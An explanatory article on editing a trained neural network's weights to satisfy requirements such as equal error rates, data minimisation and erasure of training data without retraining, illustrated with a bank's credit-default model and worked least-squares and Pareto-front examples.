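# Editing the weights of a trained neural network to meet a requirement without retraining

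## What does it mean to edit a trained network, and why not retrain it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed when the network is used. A weight edit is a direct change to a trained network's weights, meant to alter one specified behaviour and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have used such edits to correct misclassified images, change a fact that a language model repeats, remove the influence of particular training data, and narrow gaps in error rates between groups of people. The main alternative is retraining, or training the network again from the start.

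Suppose a bank uses a network to predict which loan applicants will default, and an audit after launch finds that the network makes more mistakes for one group of applicants than for another. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found such gaps when they tested credit scores on anonymised records of 50 million people. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) reports that the scores were about 5% less accurate at predicting default for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people in the bottom fifth of income than for those who earn more. The bank wants to close the gap and would like to keep the model's other decisions the same, since its staff have already tested them and built their lending around them.

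### Weights, layers and training

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes y = σ(Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants, which also count as weights. The function σ is simple and fixed, and often replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the last layer's output is the prediction.

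Suppose an applicant's income, debt and length of credit history are 2, 1 and 3 in some scaled unit. If the first row of W holds the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the layer computes 0.5×2 − 1×1 + 0.2×3 = 0.6, adds a constant of 0.1, and passes 0.7 to the next layer. Changing the weight on debt from −1 to −0.5 raises this applicant's result to 1.2. It can also change the result for every other applicant who has debt, because the same weights apply to all of them, and this side effect is most of what makes weight editing difficult.

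Real matrices are far larger. In *REPTRAN*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) set out to repair an image classifier with twelve blocks, each with two matrices of 3,072 by 768 numbers. Those matrices alone contain about 57 million weights. For the largest language models, developers report near a trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Training sets these values automatically. The network is shown examples with known outcomes, and a loss function measures how far each prediction is from the truth. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss. Every weight moves slightly in its own direction (this is one gradient step), and the process repeats many times. Our World in Data fairly compares parameters to adjustable knobs, though these knobs have no labels to show what each one does.

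The same process can cause the bank's problem. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) point out in *FairFLRep* that a network trained to minimise its overall error may disadvantage groups that are scarce in the training data. Leaving race or gender out of the inputs does not necessarily prevent this, because the network can use other features that correlate with them.

### Why requirements arrive after training

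Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2025) observe in *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* that many requirements appear only after a model is deployed, when a legislature passes a new rule, someone discovers a vulnerability, or the operator uses the model for a new purpose.

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and that one variable, the average default rate at the applicant's school, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than White ones. The complaint concerned approval rates and loan terms rather than unequal errors like the bank's, but in both cases the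 requirement came after the model was already working. Earnest then had to stop using one of its model's inputs.

A request to erase training data also necessarily comes after training. A borrower whose file helped to train the network may ask for the data to be deleted, but deleting the row from the bank's database does not change the weights it helped to set. A model that passed its audit can also stop meeting the requirement later. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a lender that starts serving a different regional mix of applicants. The overall accuracy on its dashboard holds steady, but the gap between groups widens unnoticed because nobody measures it continuously.

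### The four responses

The bank can retrain the network or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on new data in many small gradient steps. It can also post-process the network's answers, changing them after they come out, or edit the weights.

| Response | Cost | Data needed | Access needed | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Seconds or minutes for a small network on tabular data, months for a leading language model | The full training set, corrected or with the disputed records taken out | Data, training code and computing power | Everything: the result is a new network |
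| Fine-tune | Moderate | New examples of the wanted behaviour, usually with some old ones mixed in | The weights | Many or all weights, each by a little |
| Post-process the outputs | Very low | A labelled sample to set the rule | Outputs only | Nothing |
| Edit the weights | Milliseconds to minutes per edit, though some methods need long preparation | Often a small sample, sometimes a few dozen examples | The weights | Usually a chosen subset of weights |

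Post-processing is the obvious thing to try first. The bank would set a separate cut-off score for each group, which it could do even if it bought its model from a vendor. Narla tested this method on eight evaluations, including credit lending, using logistic regression and tree-based models rather than neural networks, and measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The method looks sound for large gaps but risky for small ones. The adjusted cut-offs reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 0.05. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or fitted the cut-offs on held-out data.

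It has two other limits, whatever the size of the gap. A separate cut-off requires the bank to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and Stanford HAI notes that the law bars credit-scoring companies from considering race or ethnicity. And since the weights stay as they were, post-processing cannot remove a borrower's data from the model. (Some authors use the word more broadly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts edits to the trained model as "model-level" post-processing, alongside the output-level kind.)

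Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, but it has a known weakness called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to get worse at what it learned before. Fine-tuning overlaps with editing, because several editing methods consist of a few gradient steps on selected layers.

Editing aims to be more selective. FairFLRep, a method by Openja and colleagues, addresses almost exactly the bank's situation. It finds the weights that contribute most to the unequal treatment of two groups, then searches for new values for them using a repair set of examples that the network did not see in training. On four image datasets and four tabular ones, including census income and criminal justice records, it improved fairness and preserved accuracy better than earlier repair methods.

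An edit can need very little data. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) builds its edits to language models from as few as 25 pairs of prompts, by running them through the model and comparing its internal activity. The edited models complied less often with instructions to state falsehoods or make sexist remarks. Some of the edits also affected legitimate requests for fiction and the models' general capability, which shows that a small change to shared weights can have wide effects.

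### When retraining is out of reach, and when it is the better choice

The first obstacle to retraining a large model is cost. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments) for more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of its released models, roughly a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development. No developer will repeat such a run for one person's erasure request. Cost is hardly an obstacle for the bank, though, because its network is probably small enough to retrain in an hour or so.

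The bank may not have the data it needs to retrain. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues note that privacy and intellectual property often make the original training data unavailable, particularly to an outside auditor. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) gives the example of streaming data, on which a model cannot be retrained. Even where the data can be kept, retraining requires storing the full dataset, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names as the main drawback of the method. An organisation that builds on someone else's model usually lacks the training code too. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it.

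Retraining won't necessarily close an error gap, either. If the bank repeats the same procedure on the same records, it should expect a similar gap. Adding a fairness term to the training objective or improving the data could reduce it.

For erasure, though, retraining has an advantage that no edit fully matches. A network trained only on the remaining records contains nothing from the deleted ones. An editing method must try to reproduce that network without training it, and may not have enough information to do so. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) studies methods that have access only to the model and the records to delete. Two different training sets can produce the same model, yet retraining without the deleted records can give two quite different models. A single edited model cannot be close to both. To avoid this problem, the original model must have stored extra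 information about its training data in advance, which conflicts with the goal of protecting privacy.

The effect of unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, can also depend on the order of a model's training stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained language models of 1 to 14 billion weights through the same stages in different orders, then applied the same unlearning methods. The loss of accuracy on a school mathematics test varied by more than 20% with the order of the stages. Those methods used gradient steps, but an edit computed without knowledge of the training history seems likely to have the same problem.

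*Position* (2026) argues that language-model research uses the word "unlearning" too loosely. It accepts that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible, but argues that the retrained model should remain the standard and that anyone who cannot meet it should name the weaker goal they did meet, such as stopping the model from revealing certain content. This seems right, and it matters most to the people who asked for the erasure, because they cannot tell for themselves which goal was met.

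Retraining, or at least new data, is also the better choice when a model's inputs lack the information it needs, because an edit cannot supply it. Blattner and Nelson tried scoring models tuned specifically to minority and low-income borrowers, which barely changed the accuracy gap. The cause was thin credit files, and they estimated that more informative files could remove about half of the gap. An edit might equalise the error rates on such data, but partly by making the model worse for the group it used to serve well. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that their newly trained model predicted default better than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. The two studies disagree about how much a better model can achieve, but neither gives much reason to edit the old one. Ishimoto and colleagues sensibly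 recommend full retraining for general improvement when time and data are plentiful, and repair for a specific fault when they are not.

### From single corrections to compliance

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) did much to establish editing as a task in its own right. The researchers wanted to correct individual mistakes quickly and found both common workarounds unsatisfactory. Retraining with corrected examples took too much computation, and a lookup table that overrides the network on known problem inputs fails when someone photographs the same object from another angle or rephrases the sentence.

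They defined an editor as a function that takes the weights θ and a condition c and returns new weights θ′ for which c(θ′) ≤ 0. For a classifier, c is the log-probability of the network's top class minus that of the class one wants, so it falls to zero exactly when the wanted class comes out on top. A practical editor must meet three criteria:

- **Reliability:** the edit achieves the condition.
- **Locality:** predictions on other inputs change as little as possible.
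- **Efficiency:** the edit takes little time and memory.

Locality was the hardest requirement to meet. The test network, a small image classifier with ten classes, got 6.3% of test images wrong. Using plain gradient descent to force a new label onto a single image changed that error rate by 3.8 percentage points on average, a large change for one correction. The size of the change depended heavily on which layers were edited. It was 18.3 points when the edit was limited to the first group of layers after the input layer, and 4.8 points when it was limited to the last group. A better step rule, applied to the third group, reduced the change to 1.77 points.

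Their own remedy was to simulate edits during training. They penalised the network whenever an edit failed or disturbed other predictions, and adjusted the weights so that later edits would do so less often. This halved the shift again, to 0.86 points, with no real loss of accuracy, though training took about 2.5 times as long. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they prepared existing networks in under 48 hours on one graphics card, after which each edit took less than 150 milliseconds.

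The bank could not adopt this method unchanged. It requires preparation before the edit and corrects one input at a time, whereas an error gap is measured across thousands of decisions. The three criteria have outlasted the method.

From 2022, researchers turned to language models and worked on changing single facts. Ishimoto and colleagues describe two well-known methods. MEND trains auxiliary networks that convert an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a weight update. ROME locates the layer that holds a fact and writes a new association directly into that layer's matrix. Both start from one prompt and one desired answer. Repairing a fault in a classifier, by contrast, has to carry over to unseen inputs with the same fault. Ishimoto and colleagues' repair method fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted misclassifications in an image model and took about eight minutes per repair.

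In December 2025 Kalogeropoulos and colleagues presented editing as a general tool for compliance. They expressed each requirement as a number to reduce, alongside a second number measuring how much the model's outputs changed, and trained a separate network to produce the edits. They tried requirements to use fewer input features, equalise error rates and remove weights to save computation. All their evidence comes from small networks on two tabular datasets, one about income and one about bank marketing.

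Researchers have since tried other ways of choosing edits for the same broad purpose. Malik (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing*, trains a software agent by trial and reward to choose which weights to scale or shift. In image classification, the agent cut accuracy on the examples to be forgotten to 0% and kept it above 90% on the rest. Two papers from November 2026 use language models instead. In *WeightCode* (2026), a language model writes a program that reads a network's weights and returns new ones. The program can then run on other compatible networks without the language model. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) returns to the rehearsal idea of 2020 and simulates edits while the network trains. After training, a language model inspects the network, changes its weights and checks the result, in at most 150 responses.

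## How is a requirement turned into something an edit can aim at?

Every editing method needs a target that a computer can calculate, so someone first has to replace a requirement such as "treat both groups fairly" or "forget this borrower" with a number that falls as the network comes closer to complying. Any flaw in that number carries over into the edit.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues combine this number, the requirement objective r, with the preservation objective d, which measures how far the network's outputs have moved. With θ and θ′ again standing for the old and new weights, the edit should choose the θ′ that minimises

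d(θ, θ′) + λ · r(θ′)

where λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much compliance counts relative to preservation.

### Measuring how far the outputs move

A classifier gives a probability for each possible answer, so d has to compare two lists of probabilities. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one applicant, let P be the original network's probabilities, Q the edited network's, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

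JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two networks agree exactly, it has the same value if P and Q swap places, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. The preservation objective d is its average over many applicants.

If the bank's original network gives an applicant a 30% chance of default and the edited network gives 40%, the divergence is about 0.0055. If the edit changes the prediction from 10% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37.

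Because d is an average, it can be the same for two edits that the bank's staff would regard as very different. A d of 0.03 could mean that every applicant's predicted risk went from 30% to 54%, or that the prediction was completely reversed for about one applicant in twelve and unchanged for the rest. However, d is easy to calculate, because it needs only applications to run through both networks and no record of who repaid.

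### The error gap as a number

For the bank's unequal error rates, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues start from equalised odds, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate each to be the same in every group. If a positive prediction means "will repay", the true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the network approves, and the false positive rate is the share of future defaulters whom it approves.

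A network either satisfies this criterion or fails it, but aiming an edit requires measuring how badly it fails. The equalised odds difference measures this. Fairlearn, a software library for measuring fairness, defines it as the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Suppose the bank finds the following, and an edit changes only group B's rates.

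| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Before the edit, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so r is 0.20. After the edit, both gaps are 0.05, so r is 0.05. In group B, the edited network approves 15 more of every 100 creditworthy applicants than before, and 5 more of every 100 applicants who would default.

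Suppose the edit changes the outputs by d = 0.03. Leaving the network alone scores 0 + 0.20λ, and editing it scores 0.03 + 0.05λ. The edit has the lower score only if 0.15λ > 0.03, or λ > 0.2. The bank should therefore leave the network alone at λ = 0.1 (0.020 against 0.035) and make the edit at λ = 0.5 (0.055 against 0.100). λ is the amount of change in the outputs that the bank will accept for each unit of the gap it closes.

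The choice of formula can change whether an edit is worth making. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* describes a similar measure that averages the two gaps instead of taking the larger. By that measure, the edit reduces r from 0.15 to 0.05 and is worth making only if λ exceeds 0.3. A bank using λ = 0.25 would therefore make the edit if it used the larger gap but reject it if it used the average, for the same applicants.

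Both formulas also fall to zero if the edit lowers group A's rates to 0.60 and 0.10, which helps nobody in group B. In the objective, only d discourages this, and it penalises any large change, good or bad.

### The Pareto front, and the compromises a weighted sum misses

The bank will rarely know the right λ in advance, so it can compute edits for many values and compare them. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 2. One edit dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The edits that no other edit dominates form the Pareto front, where the bank can improve one objective only by worsening the other. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues expect people who know the field to choose from this front, and advise against automating the choice.

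Trying every λ does not necessarily reveal the whole front, however. Suppose a third option closes the bank's gap completely, at d = 0.036.

| Option | d | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20λ |
| Partial edit | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 + 0.05λ |
| Full edit | 0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |

All three options are on the Pareto front, since none dominates another. But the partial edit never has the lowest score, because it beats no edit only if λ is above 0.2 and beats the full edit only if λ is below 0.12. As λ rises past 0.18, the best choice changes from no edit to the full edit.

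With r on the horizontal axis and d on the vertical, all points with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope is set by λ. Minimising the score slides this line towards the origin until it last touches the front. With a suitable slope, that last contact can be at any point on a convex front, which curves towards the origin, but on a concave front, which bulges away from it, the contact is always at one of the two extremes. The partial edit lies on such a bulge, just above the straight line between its neighbours, so no λ selects it.

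The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore calls weighted sums problematic when the shape of the front is not known beforehand, as is usual with neural networks. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found that even when the front is convex, sweeping through the weights spreads the solutions unevenly, so many settings can land in one region and few in another. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and assume, for simplicity, that some λ reaches every point.

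Exact Pareto search avoids that assumption. In *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) ask the user for a preference weight for each objective, then look for the point on the front where weight times objective is equal for all objectives. Weights of 5 for d and 3 for r pick out the partial edit, because 5 × 0.03 = 3 × 0.05. Geometrically, the weights define a ray from the origin, and the solution is where the ray crosses the front.

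Earlier gradient methods for several objectives move only in directions that lower all of them at once, so they stop at whichever point of the front they reach first. Mahapatra and Rajan's algorithm can let one objective rise by a controlled amount while another falls, so it can move along the front until it meets the ray. They prove that it converges from any starting point under mild assumptions. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tried it for fairness on small networks and census data. It gave much the same front as the weighted sum but needed fewer settings, so the concave regions may have mattered little in that case.

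### A price or a limit?

A regulator is more likely to set a limit on r than a weight for trading r off against d. The bank could then minimise d instead, subject to r being no greater than 0.05. This hard constraint selects the partial edit because it is the least disruptive option within the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a non-negotiable requirement should take this form. They use two simple functions to show that a fixed penalty can fail whatever its coefficient. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Plotted against each other, the functions trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so minimising the penalised objective leads to an end of the arc. Any coefficient below 1 leads to the end where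 sin x is 1, which breaks the limit, while any coefficient above 1 leads to the end where sin x is 0, which is lower than the limit requires and gives cos x its worst possible value.

Even when a suitable λ exists, finding it takes trial and error, because λ sets a rate of exchange and says nothing about the level that r will reach. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven training runs to find a coefficient that left a network with half of its weights. They recommend letting the algorithm adjust λ as it goes:

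λ ← max(0, λ + η(r − ε))

Here ε is the limit and η is a small step size. λ rises while r is above ε, which makes compliance count for more, and falls again once r is below ε.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest left it near 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The self-adjusting version hit the 70% target with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed coefficient. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed coefficient that worked.

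These experiments trained networks rather than editing them. If each trial is instead an edit that takes seconds, searching over λ is quick, but the concave front remains a problem however long the search. Using a limit also requires someone to choose one, and an audit that finds "unequal error rates" may not specify how much inequality is acceptable. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits preferences and proxies without a clear threshold. A network that meets a limit on the bank's sample may not meet it for next year's applicants, and a mathematical guarantee that it will requires other methods.

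### Fewer inputs, fewer weights, forgotten data

The same form works for very different requirements. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues define r for the first three below. Erasure also fits the form, though it is not one of their objectives.

| Requirement | r, the number to reduce | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Number of input features the network still uses | The weights |
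| Equal error rates | Equalised odds difference | Labelled examples, with each person's group |
| Sparsity (less computation) | Number of weights that are not zero | The weights |
| Erasure | Distance from a network that never trained on the data | That network, or a substitute test |

To stop the bank's network from using an applicant's postcode, the edit sets every weight leading out of that input to zero. The postcode then has no effect on the answer. The edit can also adjust the remaining weights to make up for the missing input.

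Changing the units changes what λ means. An equalised odds difference lies between 0 and 1, but a count of features goes up in whole steps. Since d can never rise by more than 0.693, with any λ above that value it is worthwhile to delete every feature in the network. Ramirez and colleagues point out more generally that a coefficient means nothing by itself and seldom carries over from one problem to another.

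Erasure is awkward to measure because the natural r is the distance between the edited network and one retrained without the forget set, the records whose influence should be removed. Anyone who has the retrained network doesn't need the edit. Researchers can retrain small networks to test a method, but an operator needs a substitute for this comparison. One option is a membership inference attack, which predicts whether a given record was in the training data. After the edit, it should classify erased records as training data no more often than records the network was never trained on.

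Low accuracy on the forget set is a poorer substitute. A network that had never been trained on the borrowers in that set would still predict most of them correctly, so an edit that makes the network fail on them has gone too far. The bank should also calculate the preservation objective, d, on the retain set alone. If the sample included the erased records, d would favor an edited network that answers exactly as it did before on the people it should forget.

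### Making counts and decisions smooth

Most ways of minimising the objective rely on gradients, but the gradient of a count is nearly always zero. A feature is either in use or not, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the total. Approvals have the same problem, because a small rise in an applicant's score doesn't change the decision unless the score crosses the cut-off.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues get around this with soft masks. Each input feature gets a number m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its outgoing weights, and r becomes the sum of these numbers. The editing network produces two scores for each feature, one for keeping it and one for dropping it, and converts them into m:

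m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(keep − drop)/τ))

The temperature, τ, controls how close the mask value m is to 0 or 1. If the keep score is higher by 1, m is 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature makes the mask nearly binary, but the curve is then almost flat away from the threshold, so the gradient there nearly vanishes.

Soft masks also leave a loophole. An edit could halve every mask and double the weights behind it. This would halve the sum of the masks, but the outputs would not change and the network would still use every feature.

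The straight-through estimator closes the loophole by using a hard mask of exactly 0 or 1 when the network computes its answers. The algorithm then calculates the gradient as if the mask had been the soft one. The gradient therefore belongs to a slightly different function from the one the network computes, but this compromise lets training proceed while features are fully on or off.

For fairness, the equivalent step replaces each decision with a probability, so an applicant with a 60% score counts as 0.6 of an approval. The smoothed gap can differ widely from the real one. If every creditworthy applicant in group A scores 0.55 and every one in group B scores 0.45, the smoothed gap in true positive rates is 0.10. With a cut-off at 0.5, the network approves all of them in group A and none in group B, so the real gap is 1. A lower temperature reduces this difference, but the bank should still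 recalculate r from actual decisions before relying on the result.

### Does the number capture the requirement?

An edit can bring r to zero and still miss the purpose of the requirement. With fairness, the first difficulty is choosing the criterion. Suppose the bank achieves perfect equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups, and that 80% of group A's applicants would repay but only 50% of group B's. Out of 100 applicants in group A, the network approves 68, of whom 4 default, or about 6%. Out of 100 in group B, it approves 50, of whom 10 default, or 20%. The groups have equal error rates but different approval rates, and an approved applicant in group B is more than three times as likely to default as one in group A.

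*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a general version of this. It considers three properties: a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in both groups (calibration), the average score among people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score among people without the outcome is the same in both groups. All three can hold together only if the outcome is equally common in both groups or the prediction is perfect.

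Amsterdam ran into such a conflict with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The model was not a neural network, and the city retrained it rather than editing it, but the problem of choosing r is the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
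|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure and retrained the model on reweighted data, which removed much of that gap. The gap on the last measure then grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and everyone else. In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and the city shelved it.

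Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the theorem, which rules out meeting all the criteria exactly but does not imply that every improvement on one must worsen another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. An edit that narrows one gap by moving errors around does not have this advantage, so it is wise to measure the other gaps before and after the edit.

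Another objection is that equalised odds relies on historical labels. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that a model which reproduced these labels perfectly would always satisfy equalised odds, however unjust the history. They call such criteria "bias preserving" and count 13 of them among 20 in a 2018 review. The bank also has no labels for the applicants it turned down, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid, so its r describes only the people it chose to lend to. Equalising approval rates avoids the dependence on labels, but Wachter and colleagues warn that doing this blindly could lead to loans that people cannot repay. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, object more broadly to treating a disparity in outcomes alone as evidence of discrimination.

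Counting features captures even less of data minimisation. The legal principle covers what data an organisation collects and stores, and for what purpose, as well as what its model uses. If the bank cuts the postcode out of its network but still asks for it on the form, r improves without any gain in the customer's privacy. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call the number of features a naïve measure of privacy risk because features correlate, so someone can often infer a missing one from the rest. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) adds that machine learning systems generally have no direct way to verify that data are adequate, relevant or necessary.

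Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, offer a formula closer to the legal idea. They decide separately for each person and each feature whether to keep the entry, and keep as few entries as possible within a set limit on how much the model's performance may drop. Using logistic regression on a bank marketing dataset, they could discard over 80% of the entries with a 2% loss of accuracy. Five runs with different random settings kept largely different entries, so there may be no single set of "necessary data". Their method also reduces the training data, which an edit to a finished network cannot do. Keeping less data did not reliably improve privacy. Dropping whole features, the approach closest to the edit's feature count, kept reasonable accuracy but failed to reduce the risk of re-identifying people on any dataset they tried.

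The preservation objective is also flawed, because it treats the original network's predictions as correct. Suppose the old network gave a reliable borrower a 90% chance of default. Correcting this to 10% adds 0.37 to that borrower's share of d, as much as changing a correct 10% to 90%. The bank can leave known mistakes out of the sample, or replace d with a measure of accuracy, but both need labels. Without labels, the edit will tend to keep old errors that r does not cover.

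Defenders of the approach can reply that people can at least inspect and dispute a stated objective. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about the choices behind a fairness measure, provided that the organisation publishes them with summary statistics. Lighthouse Reports could challenge Amsterdam's choice because the city disclosed its code and documentation and supplied error counts for each group. The journalists used those counts to calculate the measures the city had not chosen.

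The reply is weaker when the requirement is a penalty than when it is a limit. As Ramirez and colleagues observe, a developer can relax a requirement by lowering λ, and the change will look like routine tuning. Applicants learn almost nothing from a bank that reports λ = 0.25, whereas an auditor with the right data can check a bank's commitment to keep its equalised odds difference below 0.05.

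## How can one calculation produce the new weights?

A single calculation is enough when the requirement can be written as a list of inputs to one layer, with the change wanted in the layer's output for each. Finding the new weights is then a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to scattered points, and it has an exact solution. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) uses this approach to make language models forget. Its formula is worth deriving because several older methods are closely related to it.

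### The least-squares edit, step by step

Let W be one weight matrix in the trained network, with n inputs and m outputs. We run the forget set through the network once and record each list of n numbers that enters W. A language model gives one list per token, because it handles text token by token. The lists form the s columns of a matrix X_f. The retain set gives a matrix X_r in the same way, with t columns.

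The next step is to choose a matrix D with one column for each forget input. Each column contains the desired change in the layer's m outputs for that input.

The edit adds a matrix P to W, so the output for any input x changes from Wx to Wx + Px. Ideally P X_f would equal D and P X_r would equal zero. Both can rarely hold exactly, so the method looks for the P that minimises

(w_r/t) ‖P X_r‖² + (w_f/s) ‖P X_f − D‖² + μ ‖P‖²

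where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The first term is a preservation objective and the second a requirement objective, but both measure what happens at one layer and not at the network's final output. The third term, called a ridge, penalises large edits.

Each term is quadratic in P, so their sum is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point where the slope is zero. The slope is 2PA − 2(w_f/s) D X_fᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places and

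A = (w_r/t) X_r X_rᵀ + (w_f/s) X_f X_fᵀ + μI

with I the identity matrix. Setting the slope to zero gives PA = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of A gives the edit:

P = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ A⁻¹

| Symbol | What it does |
|---|---|
| X_f, X_r | Record what the layer receives on the forget and retain sets |
| D | Sets how far the output should move on each forget input |
| w_f, w_r | Set how much forgetting and preservation count |
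| s, t | Turn sums into averages, so that a larger set does not automatically win |
| μ | Keeps the edit small, and ensures that A has an inverse |
| A | Summarises which input directions the two sets use, and how heavily |

The product D X_fᵀ pairs each desired shift with the input that should produce it. Multiplying by A⁻¹ then reduces the edit along directions that are prominent in the retain set. A is an n × n matrix regardless of how many examples go into it, so the computation needed to solve for the edit depends on the layer's width and very little on the size of the forget set.

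### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights w = (1, 1), so its output is the sum of its inputs. The forget input is (1, 0), which gives an output of 1. The edit should lower that output by 1, so D is −1. The forget and retain sets each have a weight of 1, and the ridge is 0.01. The result depends on the retain input.

| Retain input | New weights | Forget output (was 1) | Retain output | Output on (0, 1) (was 1) |
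|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.01, 1) | 0.01 | 1 → 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.03, 2.26) | 0.03 | 1.40 → 1.38 | 2.26 |
| (1, 0) | (0.50, 1) | 0.50 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 |

With a retain input of (0, 1), the forget and retain inputs are orthogonal. A has 1.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so P is (−1, 0) divided by 1.01, or about (−0.99, 0). The retain output stays at 1, and the forget output falls to about 0.01 rather than 0 because of the ridge.

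When the retain input is (0.8, 0.6), the inputs overlap. Lowering the first weight by 0.97 reduces the retain output by 0.78, so the formula raises the second weight by 1.26, which adds back 0.76. Both goals are nearly met, but the output on (0, 1), an input in neither set, rises from 1 to 2.26. Only the ridge term in the objective limits this increase, and at 0.01 it is weak.

When the forget and retain inputs are identical, the output cannot be both 0 and 1. It ends up near 0.50, which meets neither goal. A larger w_r only moves the output toward 1. At w_r = 100, the output is 0.99 and the edit has almost no effect.

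Adding (0, 1) to the retain set limits the jump by holding that input's output to 1.28. However, the forget output then stops at 0.20 and the output on (0.8, 0.6) drops from 1.40 to 0.93, because two weights cannot satisfy three separate requirements. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of weights for each output, which gives it much more freedom to satisfy such requirements, but a retain sample that covers the model's normal use will take up much of that freedom.

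### Which matrices can take the edit

The formula controls the shift Px, so it works best where the rest of the network uses the matrix's output directly. In the bank's small network, the function σ follows each hidden layer and may distort or erase the shift, so the formula works best on the last layer, whose outputs are the raw scores.

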